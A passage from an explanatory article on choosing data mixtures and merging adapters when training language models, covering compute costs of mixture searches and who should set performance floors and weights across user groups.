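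Developers also have to repeat the search when their data changes. Chen and colleagues changed their list of source domains five times, and recomputing the whole mixture each time took 832 proxy runs in total. Keeping the old proportions among the unchanged domains reduced that to 216 runs and preserved 95% of the improvement. This shortcut could be risky with floors. If a new dataset displaces an old source that a protected domain depends on, the developer can't raise that source's share without also raising the shares of all the other unchanged domains.

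Hu and colleagues train an adapter for each source domain, a small set of extra parameters attached to the model they are already training, and merge the adapters to imitate different mixtures without separate proxy models. They fit one surrogate per evaluation domain, so a developer could add floors. In pretraining, the method matched MergeMix with up to 14% less computation and had 5% to 6% better average perplexity than Olmix. When they trained a 530-million-parameter model on one new dataset after another, the method reduced forgetting by 27% on average, and by 71% on Reddit text, compared with using no old data.

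The repeated version of Mixture-Trained Merging took 70% to 75% of the training needed to produce the full set of specialists, because each round continues from the last. A version with a single round took twice as much training as the specialists. These figures count only training. The searches also need a great deal of testing, since every merge has to answer all the benchmark questions.

### Who chooses the numbers?

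Choosing weights and floors means deciding how much one group of users should give up for another. Engineers can estimate how much a floor would lower performance elsewhere, but whoever is responsible for the product should decide whether a customer-service model may lose 2 points on safety in exchange for better coding. For a smaller language, the developer should also ask people who speak it, since they will notice a loss that an English-speaking team might consider minor.

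Floors are easier than weights for people outside the engineering team to set. A manager, a customer or a regulator can discuss a rule such as "safety may not fall by more than 1 point", but a weight of 2.9 means little without the scale and the score curves behind it. They should set the floors before anyone sees the results, or the team will be tempted to adjust the floors to fit the mixture with the best average. The people who asked for a floor can then use its multiplier to decide whether they still want it, for example if keeping the last point of reading lowers the average by 1.25 points.
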